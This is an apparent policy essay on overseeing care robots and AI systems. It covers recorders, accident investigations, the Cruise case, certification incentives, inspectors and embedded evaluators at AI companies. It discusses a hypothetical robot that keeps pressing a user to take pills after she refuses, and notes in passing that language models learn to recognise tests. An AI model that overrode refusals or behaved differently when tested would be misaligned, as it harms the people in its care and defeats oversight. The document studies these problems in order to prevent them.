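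The recorder stores information about the robot, including its manufacturer and the contact details of a responsible person. It adds time-stamped records of what the robot senses and does. The draft suggests saving movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. The recorder saves spoken or typed commands and the robot's replies as they occur. It can also store a code for each decision, with a reason such as "obstacle detected". Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

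In the pill example, this would be much better than "20:14, pill not taken". Investigators could read what the user and the robot said, and work out from the joint positions how long the robot held out the glass. But nearly all the fields for sensing and action are optional, including those for the decision and its reason, and each maker chooses what its decision codes mean. With one image every ten seconds, a two-second head-shake has about a one-in-five chance of being captured.

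The recorder also overwrites its oldest records when it is full. The draft's example images take up about 300 kilobytes each, so a robot that saved them around the clock would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day. A 32-gigabyte card would hold at most 12 days of pictures. That is enough to investigate a fall, but not a case in which a robot wore someone down over two months.

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* does not settle who may read the records. Winfield (2022) describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and its format. IEEE 7001 calls for logs that investigators can use, and the EU's Machinery Regulation reserves its records for national authorities, so a user's daughter would mostly depend on the maker's goodwill for access. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and on how people interact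 with them, a manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the maker. The engineer is useful because the maker may be the only one who knows what its codes mean. But the investigation is not very independent if the others cannot read the logs without that engineer's help.

### Staged accidents

A British research project called RoboTIPS tested the recorder by staging robot accidents, with volunteers as victims and witnesses. Other volunteers acted as investigators and had to work out what had happened from interviews, the scene and the recorder's data.

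The project piloted its first scenario in April 2022 and ran it in full that July. In it, a neighbour found an older person on the floor while the care robot they lived with wandered about without having called for help. Both pairs of investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the incident. RoboTIPS staged a second investigation in June 2023, about a girl who became unhealthily attached to a robot dog after a software virus changed its behaviour. The organisers did not act out the harm to the girl, but the investigators identified the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from testimony and the recorder.

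*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a trial investigation. In the simulation, a warehouse worker, "Paul", wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He scuffled with a colleague, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then went back to work alone, against advice, and a box fell on his face. The suit's recorder stored 12 readings a second, but a fault that day stopped it from saving any data from the sensors on Paul's muscles.

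The investigators established that the box fell because the suit had lost power, since every reading dropped to zero at that moment. They were much less sure about the scuffle. The suit's arms had not moved, which suggested that Paul had not pushed his colleague, but without the muscle data they could not rule it out. They recommended a fail-safe for power cuts and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. They also suggested that the recorder regularly log that the robot is working, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder has broken.

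The two investigators found the data hard to interpret and wished they had had an expert on such suits. They thought reading the logs before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that logs can mislead because they are persuasive and record only part of what happened.

These trials show that investigators can use such a recorder under fairly realistic conditions. They don't show how much the recorder helps, because no second team tried to solve the same case without it. The organisers also planned the cause of each accident, such as a power cut or a virus, and the care robot followed a predefined programme, so none of the investigators had to explain something a robot had learned.

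### The Cruise case

Driverless cars have been a harder test of outside oversight, because companies run them on public roads with regulators watching. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

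Cruise later hired engineers, who found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a minor side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic. If it had recognised what had happened, it should have stayed where it was. The dragging therefore occurred because the software misread the collision and gave priority to clearing the road, which was reasonable in most crashes.

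Cruise had a full recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, reported that staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. At several meetings they tried to play the video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it. Cruise showed journalists a version that ended before the car moved again. It also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had deliberately misled them.

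California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the whole video. Several authorities then acted:

| Date | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
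| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent over $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. The company stopped all its driverless services within days, recalled 950 cars to change their software, and lost its chief executive in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it gave cost and growing competition as its reasons.

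The recorder worked in this case, but the company decided what to tell people about the recording. Having several agencies involved helped because they could share what they knew. A home robot's maker could leave out just as much, and there would probably be no second agency to notice.

A separate investigator can go further than a regulator that depends on the company's account. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates air crashes, traced the failure to the software's design. The car had detected the woman more than five seconds before it hit her, but its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture and the lack of state and federal oversight.

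### Reporting crashes

Cruise violated a June 2021 NHTSA order when it left the dragging out of its report. The order required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. They had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, within one day and update the report after ten days. Companies with driverless cars also had to report minor crashes every month.

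NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 to reduce paperwork that was of little use for safety. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes. They can leave out minor crashes of driverless cars if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, and crashes with driver assistance if towing was the only reason to report them. A longer deadline may make first reports more accurate, but it would not fix cases like Cruise's, where the company left out something it already knew. Losing minor reports matters more if aviation is the model, because airlines learn a good deal from events that hurt nobody.

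Even under the original order, outsiders could not calculate crash rates from the reports alone, because the reports list crashes but not miles driven. A company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential.

General consumer law in the United States requires makers of home robots to report dangerous defects, but pestering users would not clearly count as one. A reporting rule for care robots could require makers to state how many times users refused their robots' offers and how often the robots then offered again. A regulator could use both numbers to compare different makers' robots. The rule would also need penalties for false reports and a way to check a sample of reports against the robots' records.

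### One agency for robots, or many?

NHTSA has not always had the expertise to investigate software. When Toyota drivers complained that their cars accelerated by themselves, it had to ask NASA for help, and in 2011 NASA found no electronic cause. The law professor Ryan Calo opens his 2014 Brookings paper, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, with this story. He argues that the United States can't keep borrowing NASA's engineers and needs a permanent body with expertise in robotics.

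Calo argues for a robotics commission because different robots have important traits in common. They can injure people physically, they can behave in useful ways that nobody predicted, and people react to them as if they were social beings. Yet separate agencies deal with drones, cars and surgical robots and seldom learn from each other. The aviation regulator, for example, was slow to consider how drones affect privacy because its expertise was in safety. Nevada's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2011, defined them so broadly that it covered many ordinary cars, and the state had to replace the definition. The commission would advise agencies, courts and legislators but would not make rules, at least at first.

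Critics soon raised objections. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* used bureaucratic precedents to argue that such a body would probably not remain advisory. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that Calo had not mentioned existing federal efforts to coordinate robotics.

Another option is to leave robots to each sector's regulators. Winfield and Jirotka quote RoboLaw, an EU research project, which concluded that some robots may need new rules but that existing laws can cover many others if legislators adapt them well. A care regulator knows how nurses may persuade a reluctant patient, which an expert on drones probably doesn't. *Robot Accident Investigation* proposes that England's care and workplace regulators set up their own branches for robot accidents, because they probably lack the necessary expertise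 today. Calo's argument is stronger for technical work, since reading a control model's logs takes similar skills whether the model drives a car or offers a pill. A shared technical unit could do that work for every sector, as NASA did for NHTSA, and leave each regulator to judge whether the robot's conduct was acceptable.

The United States still has no such unit, and recent proposals have a different purpose. In February 2026, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill for a national commission on robotics, according to The Robot Report. Four senators introduced the Senate version, the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026), on 4 June. The commission would have 18 members, report within two years and close 18 months later. It would study competitiveness, supply chains, the workforce and national security. The bill does not list safety as a topic, although the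 commission could study any other matter it considered appropriate. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte at Robots Made in America*, Obernolte said that humanoids could one day look after the elderly, but the bill he sponsors would not require anyone to examine how they should treat the people in their care.

### Can an investigator trace a learned value?

Suppose the user in the pill example refuses one evening, but the robot keeps offering the pills. After the sixth offer, she gets up to leave the room, falls and breaks her hip. Investigators arrive the next morning and find that the recorder worked perfectly.

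They can establish what happened fairly easily, because the log contains her refusals, the robot's replies and the position of its arm. An identifier like the one China proposes would let them trace the robot to its manufacturer.

Finding out why the robot made a sixth offer is harder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers robots with an *ethical governor*, which checks possible actions against explicit rules, much as a guardrail does. The black box would record the governor's internal states, so investigators could find out exactly why the robot chose wrongly. A trained control model has no list of rules to check. Its internal states are millions or billions of numbers, and the log may contain only "offer pill". If the robot explains its choice, the explanation may not help much. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues, in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible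 social robots*, caution against taking a robot's account of itself at face value.

Investigators could learn more by experiment. If the manufacturer has kept the exact version of the model, investigators can test it in similar scenes, change one detail at a time, and count how often it makes another offer. Suppose it stops when users say "no" firmly but continues in 70 of 100 scenes when they sound hesitant. The sixth offer was then part of a pattern in which the model has learned to treat hesitation as a reason to persist. But the draft standard has no dedicated field for the model's version. The images it calls for are also too far apart in time to replay the evening exactly, so investigators would have to rebuild the scene with actors or in simulation.

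Investigators then need to find out where the habit came from. The demonstrators may have earned a bonus for each completed handover, or reviewers may have discarded recordings of refusals. The training reward may have counted an untaken pill as a failure. The daughter may have told the robot to ask again, or an update may have spread behavior that worked in other homes. The log would look much the same in all five cases.

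*Robot Accident Investigation* recommends why-because analysis, in which investigators ask of each suspected cause whether the accident would have happened without it. They can often answer by reasoning if the suspected cause is a missing alarm. If it is a learned habit, they might have to retrain the model without the suspect data, which is expensive and could still mislead them. If the demonstrations and the reward each taught persistence, removing either one would leave the robot just as persistent, and the test would seem to show that neither was a cause. Testing every combination of five suspected causes would take up to 31 new training runs.

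At this point, investigators often can't trace the cause further for practical reasons too. The manufacturer may have bought its control model from another company, which may have bought recordings from a third. Perhaps nobody kept the discarded recordings or the instructions to demonstrators. Even if investigators could identify the young worker who steered the robot through a handover two years earlier, they would probably find that the worker had done what the job required.

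Investigators may therefore be able to show what the robot did and, with more work, that its model tends to do it, but they will seldom be able to prove who taught it. That matters a great deal to a court that has to divide the costs of a broken hip among a manufacturer, a model supplier and a daughter. It matters less for safety, because a regulator can order the manufacturer to make its robots stop after a second refusal without knowing where the habit came from. A law could make it easier to establish the model's tendency and its source by requiring companies to keep each released version of a model, along with the written criteria and instructions that guided its training. The criteria and instructions take up little space compared with the training data, and they record the decisions of the people who had the most control.

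### Recording in someone's home

A recorder detailed enough to help investigators would also record a great deal about the person it protects. In The Next Web (2022), members of the RoboTIPS project say that the ethical black box should record everything a robot acts on, which can include voices and images. For a care robot, that could mean pictures of its user undressed, her conversations with her doctor, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves the question of how to protect privacy to further research.

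One solution would be to store short notes, such as "refusal, 20:14" and "second offer, 20:16", instead of sound and pictures. But the robot can only note a refusal it recognises. If it pressed the user to take her pill because it had not understood her, the log would contain no refusal, and she would seem to have taken the pill slowly but willingly. Investigators need the original sound most when the robot's notes are wrong.

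Recording only the moments that matter may be enough. A robot that kept sound and images only for ten minutes around each evening's pill would store less than 1% of the day. It could keep those recordings for three months, long enough to show a gradual change, and overwrite everything else within a day or two unless somebody reported an accident. This would miss unexpected harm at other times of day, which is a real drawback.

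Who can hear the recordings matters as much as how much the robot records. The daughter may want to hear how the robot treats her mother, but the same recording could include her mother complaining about her to a neighbour. The manufacturer may want the recordings as training data. Cockpit microphones raised a similar problem in aviation. United States law bars investigators from releasing the audio, though they publish relevant parts as a transcript. A care robot's recordings could likewise stay encrypted in the home until the user or her legal representative released them, or an investigator obtained an order after a serious injury. The user should also be able to listen to them herself, since she may be the only person who suspects anything is wrong.

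## What would keep these institutions working once most robots are reliable?

Investigators, staged refusals and stored recordings cost money every year, whether or not anyone finds a fault. The expense is easy to justify while care robots often make mistakes. If the robots improve until they hardly ever press a user who has refused, a nursing home manager may wonder why a certified robot costs more, and a finance minister may wonder why the state employs accident investigators when accidents are so rare.

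### Who keeps paying?

Fees are the simplest source of money. A maker pays the certifier for each test, so the certifier's income grows with the market and doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote. But that income comes from the same companies whose robots the certifier may have to fail.

Insurers have a different motive, because they pay for accidents. In 1893 the engineer William Henry Merrill went to Chicago to assess the fire risk from electrical equipment at the World's Fair. The next year, with insurers' backing, he opened a small testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901. Insurers wanted to know which wires and lamps were likely to start fires, and manufacturers wanted a good result to show their customers. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' money, and many American cities and shops began to require tested goods. Electrical fires are a much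 smaller worry than they were in 1893, but the business has lasted, and UL's commercial arm listed its shares in New York in 2024.

Care robots fit this pattern only in part. An insurer has to pay if a robot drops someone, so it has a reason to ask for tests of grip and balance. But nobody files a claim because a robot asked five times about a pill. The insurer's motive also weakens as robots improve. If claims average $200 a year for an uncertified robot and $100 for a certified one, the insurer can offer a discount of up to $100 for certification. If those claims fall to $20 and $10, it can offer at most $10, which may not cover the cost of the certificate.

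Large buyers can demand certificates too. In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) credits international standards bodies with spreading cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, but thinks market forces do too little to spread practices far removed from a sale. A nursing home can ask how a robot handles refusals before buying it, but is much less likely to ask whether, two years earlier, a subcontractor paid demonstrators a bonus for each completed handover.

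Regulators can also give companies a reason to maintain a good safety record by granting wider permissions to those that have one. American rules long kept most twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985 the regulator allowed 120 minutes, and from 1988 180 minutes, for operators and aircraft with a good enough record. The 180-minute limit required engines that shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours, and airlines could lose the permission if the rate rose. Similarly, a care robot could start by offering pills only while a nurse is in the building, and its maker could earn permission for night work. Such a system also gives makers a reason to hide failures, so the record should be based on events that outsiders can count.

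### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more ambitious way to pay for oversight. A government would license several private regulators, and every company in the field would have to hire one of them. The government would decide what outcomes the regulators must achieve and leave the methods to them. In one example from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), private bank regulators would have to meet thresholds for consumers' access to credit. Officials would assess each regulator before licensing it and keep auditing it afterwards.

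For care robots, the government might require that robots follow fewer than one in 1,000 clear refusals with a third offer, and still offer at least 98% of doses on time. One regulator might check compliance with hired actors, while another might sample recordings from real homes. Whichever found a cheaper way to meet the targets would win more clients, so investors would have a reason to fund better inspection.

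Makers may hire whichever regulator looks least closely. The government can prevent this only if it measures outcomes without relying on the regulators' own figures, which requires some of the expertise it had hoped to buy in. It also has to pay regulators in the right way. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a formal model of such a market to show that rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking, so the regulators gain little from looking harder. The paper recommends paying them routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught.

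That advice suits reliable robots because a regulator that earned money only from violations would lose its income once the robots stopped breaking rules, or would start treating trivial faults as serious. Someone still has to find out what the regulator missed. The model also depends on a government strong enough to make every company hire a regulator.

### How certification could spread or unravel

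A small model shows why success can undermine certification. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them for robots.

Suppose certification costs a maker *c* and earns it *s* regardless of what other makers do, for example through cheaper insurance. Let *p* be the share of makers already certified. As *p* rises, more buyers treat a certificate as normal and distrust a robot without one, which makes certification worth a further *bp* to the maker. The maker certifies if *s* + *bp* exceeds *c*.

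With *c* = 10, *s* = 4 and *b* = 9, the condition is 4 + 9*p* > 10, so *p* has to exceed two thirds. Above that share, certification spreads to every maker, but below it makers let their certificates lapse, which gives the others less reason to keep theirs. If no makers were certified, a government would have to offer each one a subsidy of slightly more than 6. It could cut the subsidy to just over 3 once a third of makers were certified, and end it once more than two thirds were.

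Now suppose certified robots are so safe that insurers and the public lose interest as these robots spread, so that *s* falls to 4(1 − *p*). The benefit is then 4(1 − *p*) + 9*p*, or 4 + 5*p*. Even when every maker is certified, the benefit is only 9, which is less than the cost.

| Share of makers certified | Benefit if *s* stays at 4 | Benefit if *s* falls to 4(1 − *p*) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
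| None | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| One third | 7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 10 | 7.3 | 10 |
| All | 13 | 9 | 10 |

In the second case, each maker can save 1 by dropping out, even if all the others stay. As makers leave, accidents return and *s* rises again, but the pressure from other makers falls more than twice as fast as *s* rises, so makers keep leaving until none are certified.

The result depends on how much interest fades. If *s* fell only to 2 when all makers were certified, certification would survive once more than about 86% of them had it. Cheaper inspection, perhaps done partly by robots, would also help. At a cost of 8, certification would survive even in the pessimistic version once more than 80% of makers had it. A fine of more than 6 for selling an uncertified robot would make certification worthwhile whatever share of makers had it, as long as legislators kept the fine in place during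 the quiet years.

### Inspectors who rarely find anything

Inspectors may also miss a larger share of faults as faults become rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists many later experiments that found the same pattern, including some that used mammograms or driving hazards.

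*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners were also more likely to miss rare targets. In breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

If the same rates applied to people who check recordings of care robots, an inspector who watches 1,000 recordings would miss 16 of the 100 bad ones when robots mishandle 10% of refusals, and three of the ten bad ones when robots mishandle 1%. Users would be much better off in the second case, even though the inspector would be worse at spotting faults. The danger is that an update introduces a new fault after years in which she has seen almost none. Results from brief visual searches also may not carry over to listening to a conversation, where a fault may build up over several minutes.

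A regulator could deliberately mix staged failures into the recordings. If it added 100 to those 1,000, about one in ten would again show a failure, and by Wolfe's figures the inspector would miss 16% of failures instead of 30%. Because the regulator knows where the staged failures are, it could also check how many of them she finds. If she found 80, it could estimate that she catches roughly 80% of the real ones.

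The evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help searchers, including having them work in pairs and making them slow down. The only one that helped gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also led them to raise more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen everything. Larger rewards for rare targets can improve detection, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity affected searchers more than reward did. Inspectors may also learn to recognise an actor's voice, as language models learn to recognise a test. For the most serious faults, a second inspector may be worth the extra wages.

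### Inspectors who depend on the company

An alert inspector can still fail if the company employs her or controls what she sees. Aviation, the model for many proposals to govern robots, had such a failure with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. The MAX's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel later found that the FAA had known too little about it to judge it independently.

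Airliners were so safe by 2018 that Congress saw room for the FAA to delegate more of its work to manufacturers, and a law of 5 October required it to do so. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators found a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39% of those who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. Delegation made the design flaw easier for people outside Boeing to overlook, though it didn't create the flaw. A law of December 2020 gave the FAA a say over which employees do this work and made it illegal to interfere with them.

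An outside certifier can also depend on the company it inspects. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, a notified body of the kind that will assess some robots under the Machinery Regulation, had approved PIP's quality system and inspected its factory for years. But PIP was its paying client. PIP also knew when the inspectors were coming, so staff could hide the silicone and the paperwork. The inspectors checked procedures and did not test implants. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons noticed too many ruptures. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

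The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on signs of trouble. The EU's newer law on medical devices requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. A robot updated monthly would change 60 times in that period. Its maker could show an auditor an instruction to count a recorded refusal as a success, then give its raters a different instruction afterward. A certifier could catch this more easily by buying a few robots anonymously and staging refusals with them.

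The best evidence on how to reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them together. A regulator could copy all three for care robots, although a robot's conversations are harder to check than a factory's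 emissions.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders examine their work from within. None of the agreements described here involves a robot maker, but they test whether an evaluator can be independent while relying on the company for access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the first agreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has six people at Anthropic with much the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

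One encouraging early result is that evaluators have been willing to disagree publicly with the company hosting them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the evaluators disclose this and describe much of what was missing, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust, though they cannot check it.

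OpenAI has accepted narrower pilots with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One is the research group Transluce, whose staff get six weeks under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and bars them from publishing results about models it uses only internally. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full findings.

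Another evaluator, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a further restriction quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised.

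Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complain that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat. The company replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Access to chat would also matter at a robot company, because a manager who wanted reviewers to throw out recordings of refusals would be more likely to tell them in a chat message than to write it in a safety report.

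Funding complicates evaluators' independence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of the company's models. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Paying an evaluator is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists independence, including owning no shares in the company, among the things evaluators need. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

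Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's published disagreement is some evidence against the worry about friendships. The objection about access is harder to answer, because although Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Only a law could give evaluators the same security. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators.

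Evaluators inside a robot company could use a method from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or refute them. For example, if the company claims that its robots stop offering after a second refusal, the evaluators could search the recordings for counterexamples and look for rewards that would encourage a third offer.

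### Rotation, levies and expiry dates

Changing auditors regularly limits how close they can get to a company. EU law generally makes listed companies change their audit firm after ten years. But only a few laboratories may know how to test a care robot, and a new laboratory needs months to understand how the maker trains its robots. Rotating individual inspectors within a laboratory would lose less knowledge, though the laboratory would still want to keep the maker as a client.

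Publicly funded institutions don't need to please a client, but governments tend to cut budgets when nothing seems to be going wrong. Funding from a levy on each robot sold would depend less on public alarm. At $50 a robot, the 40,000 or so humanoids that Chinese makers shipped in the first half of 2026 would have raised $2 million, enough for a small team of inspectors. Revenue would grow with sales even as accidents became rarer, though legislators could still divert the money or abolish the levy.

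Under a *sunset review*, a rule or an agency expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977, usually every 12 years. The reviews force someone to ask whether an inspection still finds anything. They also give companies a regular chance to get rid of an inspection that seems unnecessary only because it is preventing problems. Before each review of the rules for care robots, the regulator could suspend a requirement for a small, closely watched group of robots and see whether their conduct got worse. It should not do this with protections against serious injury.

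### When the institutions last too long

If these institutions survive, they may preserve their founders' values. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, 90% of doctors said they preferred not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. When researchers repeated the questions in the late 1970s, 97% of doctors preferred to tell them. A standard for care robots written by a committee of respected doctors in 1961 might have required the robots to deceive a dying woman who asked whether she was getting worse, and every certifier would then have tested robots against that requirement.

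The pressure that keeps makers certifying their robots also keeps them on an outdated standard. In the first version of the model, a certificate is worth 13 to a maker when all the others have one too. A certificate for a better standard that no one else has adopted is worth only 4, so no maker will switch alone. The experiment by Jackson and Williams suggests that robots may also influence the people who are supposed to correct them, so consulting those people may only seem to confirm the old rule.

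Robots are technically easier to correct than a profession. Doctors took almost two decades to change their habits, while a maker can send a new rule to every robot overnight. But a company or government could remove a protection just as quickly, so the procedure for changing a rule matters as much as the rule itself.

A standard could require more frequent review of its ethical clauses than of its technical ones. The format of a robot's records can stay the same for decades, but the limit on the number of times a robot may offer a pill could come up for review every five years. The old limit should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that makers gain nothing from delay. Reviewers could look at complaints and at how often users overrule their robots, and consult people who have never lived with one. The minority versions that Beltoft and colleagues propose would help, because some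 homes would already have tried the alternative.

Buyers could also accept certificates under either the old or the new version for a few years. In the model, makers certified under either version would then count towards *p*, and the first to switch would lose nothing. But the overlap has to end, or makers that prefer the weaker version will never leave it.

Some rules should be harder to change than others. Most people would not want a narrow majority on a committee to abolish a competent patient's right to refuse a pill. Requiring a large majority to weaken that right, and a smaller one to strengthen it, would guard against pressure from robot makers who want to show that patients take more of their pills. But it would also make it harder to fix a rule that protects refusal too strongly, such as one that made robots accept a first "no" so readily that forgetful patients often missed doses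 they wanted.

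## Could reliable robots help to teach and check other robots?

These institutions take up a lot of people's time, and robots that already behave well might save some of it. A robot that reliably stops when a patient refuses a pill could demonstrate this to newer robots, and a model could watch their recordings and pick out the bad ones. If that worked, each trustworthy system would make the next one easier to train and oversee, and inspection would take less of people's time as robots spread.

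### AI guardians

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni made an early case for this in 2016, in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They argued that people can't do all the oversight themselves, because systems that keep learning may drift from their programmers' guidelines, can be opaque even to those programmers, and make many choices on their own. They therefore proposed *AI guardians*, separate systems that check whether a working system has strayed and bring it back.

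Different guardians would do different jobs. A monitor would travel with a self-driving car and make sure the car doesn't learn to speed from the drivers around it. An interrogator would look for the cause of a series of drone crashes, and an auditor would review a hospital program's treatment advice. An enforcer would warn a company whose computers were repeatedly hacked, then alert its clients if the company did nothing. An "ethics bot" would infer a person's moral preferences from records of their behaviour and guide their machines in matters the law leaves to individuals.

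A monitor would suit the care robot well, since it could detect when the robot began making third offers. It is less clear that an ethics bot would, because records might show that a woman takes her pill most evenings, but not whether she wanted it or gave in.

A guardian doesn't have to be cleverer than the system it watches. The Etzionis compare it to a circuit breaker, which is reliable, far simpler than a house's wiring, and can be tripped by anyone. They also ask who will guard the guardians, and answer that people should have the last word and that every system needs an off switch. This answer gives people authority over guardians but doesn't explain how they would find out that one had gone wrong.

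### What models already do in robot training

Models now produce some of the examples that robots learn from. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes DreamGen, a system that adapts a video generator to a particular robot, generates videos of the robot doing tasks, and works out which movements would produce them. In *BWM* (2026), a control model learned two tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell, from 25 generated examples of each. It succeeded 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a model trained on real data. But models trained on data from six other generators did worse than the one trained on real data, with success rates from 14% to 58%, so the choice of generator matters a lot. Neither task involved a person who could object. To produce a scene with a reluctant patient, a generator would have to invent how she refuses and what the robot does next, and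 the robot would learn from whatever the generator invented.

Models also score robots' attempts, a job people did in the laundry and espresso training. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on scoring videos of robots from 1 to 5 and found none that was reliable across tasks. They then trained their own models on 45,000 scored attempts. A real robot learned better from the scores of one of these models than from those of a Google model, though human scores still worked best. Most existing recordings show successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A model trained to score care robots would similarly lack examples of patients refusing if reviewers had discarded those recordings.

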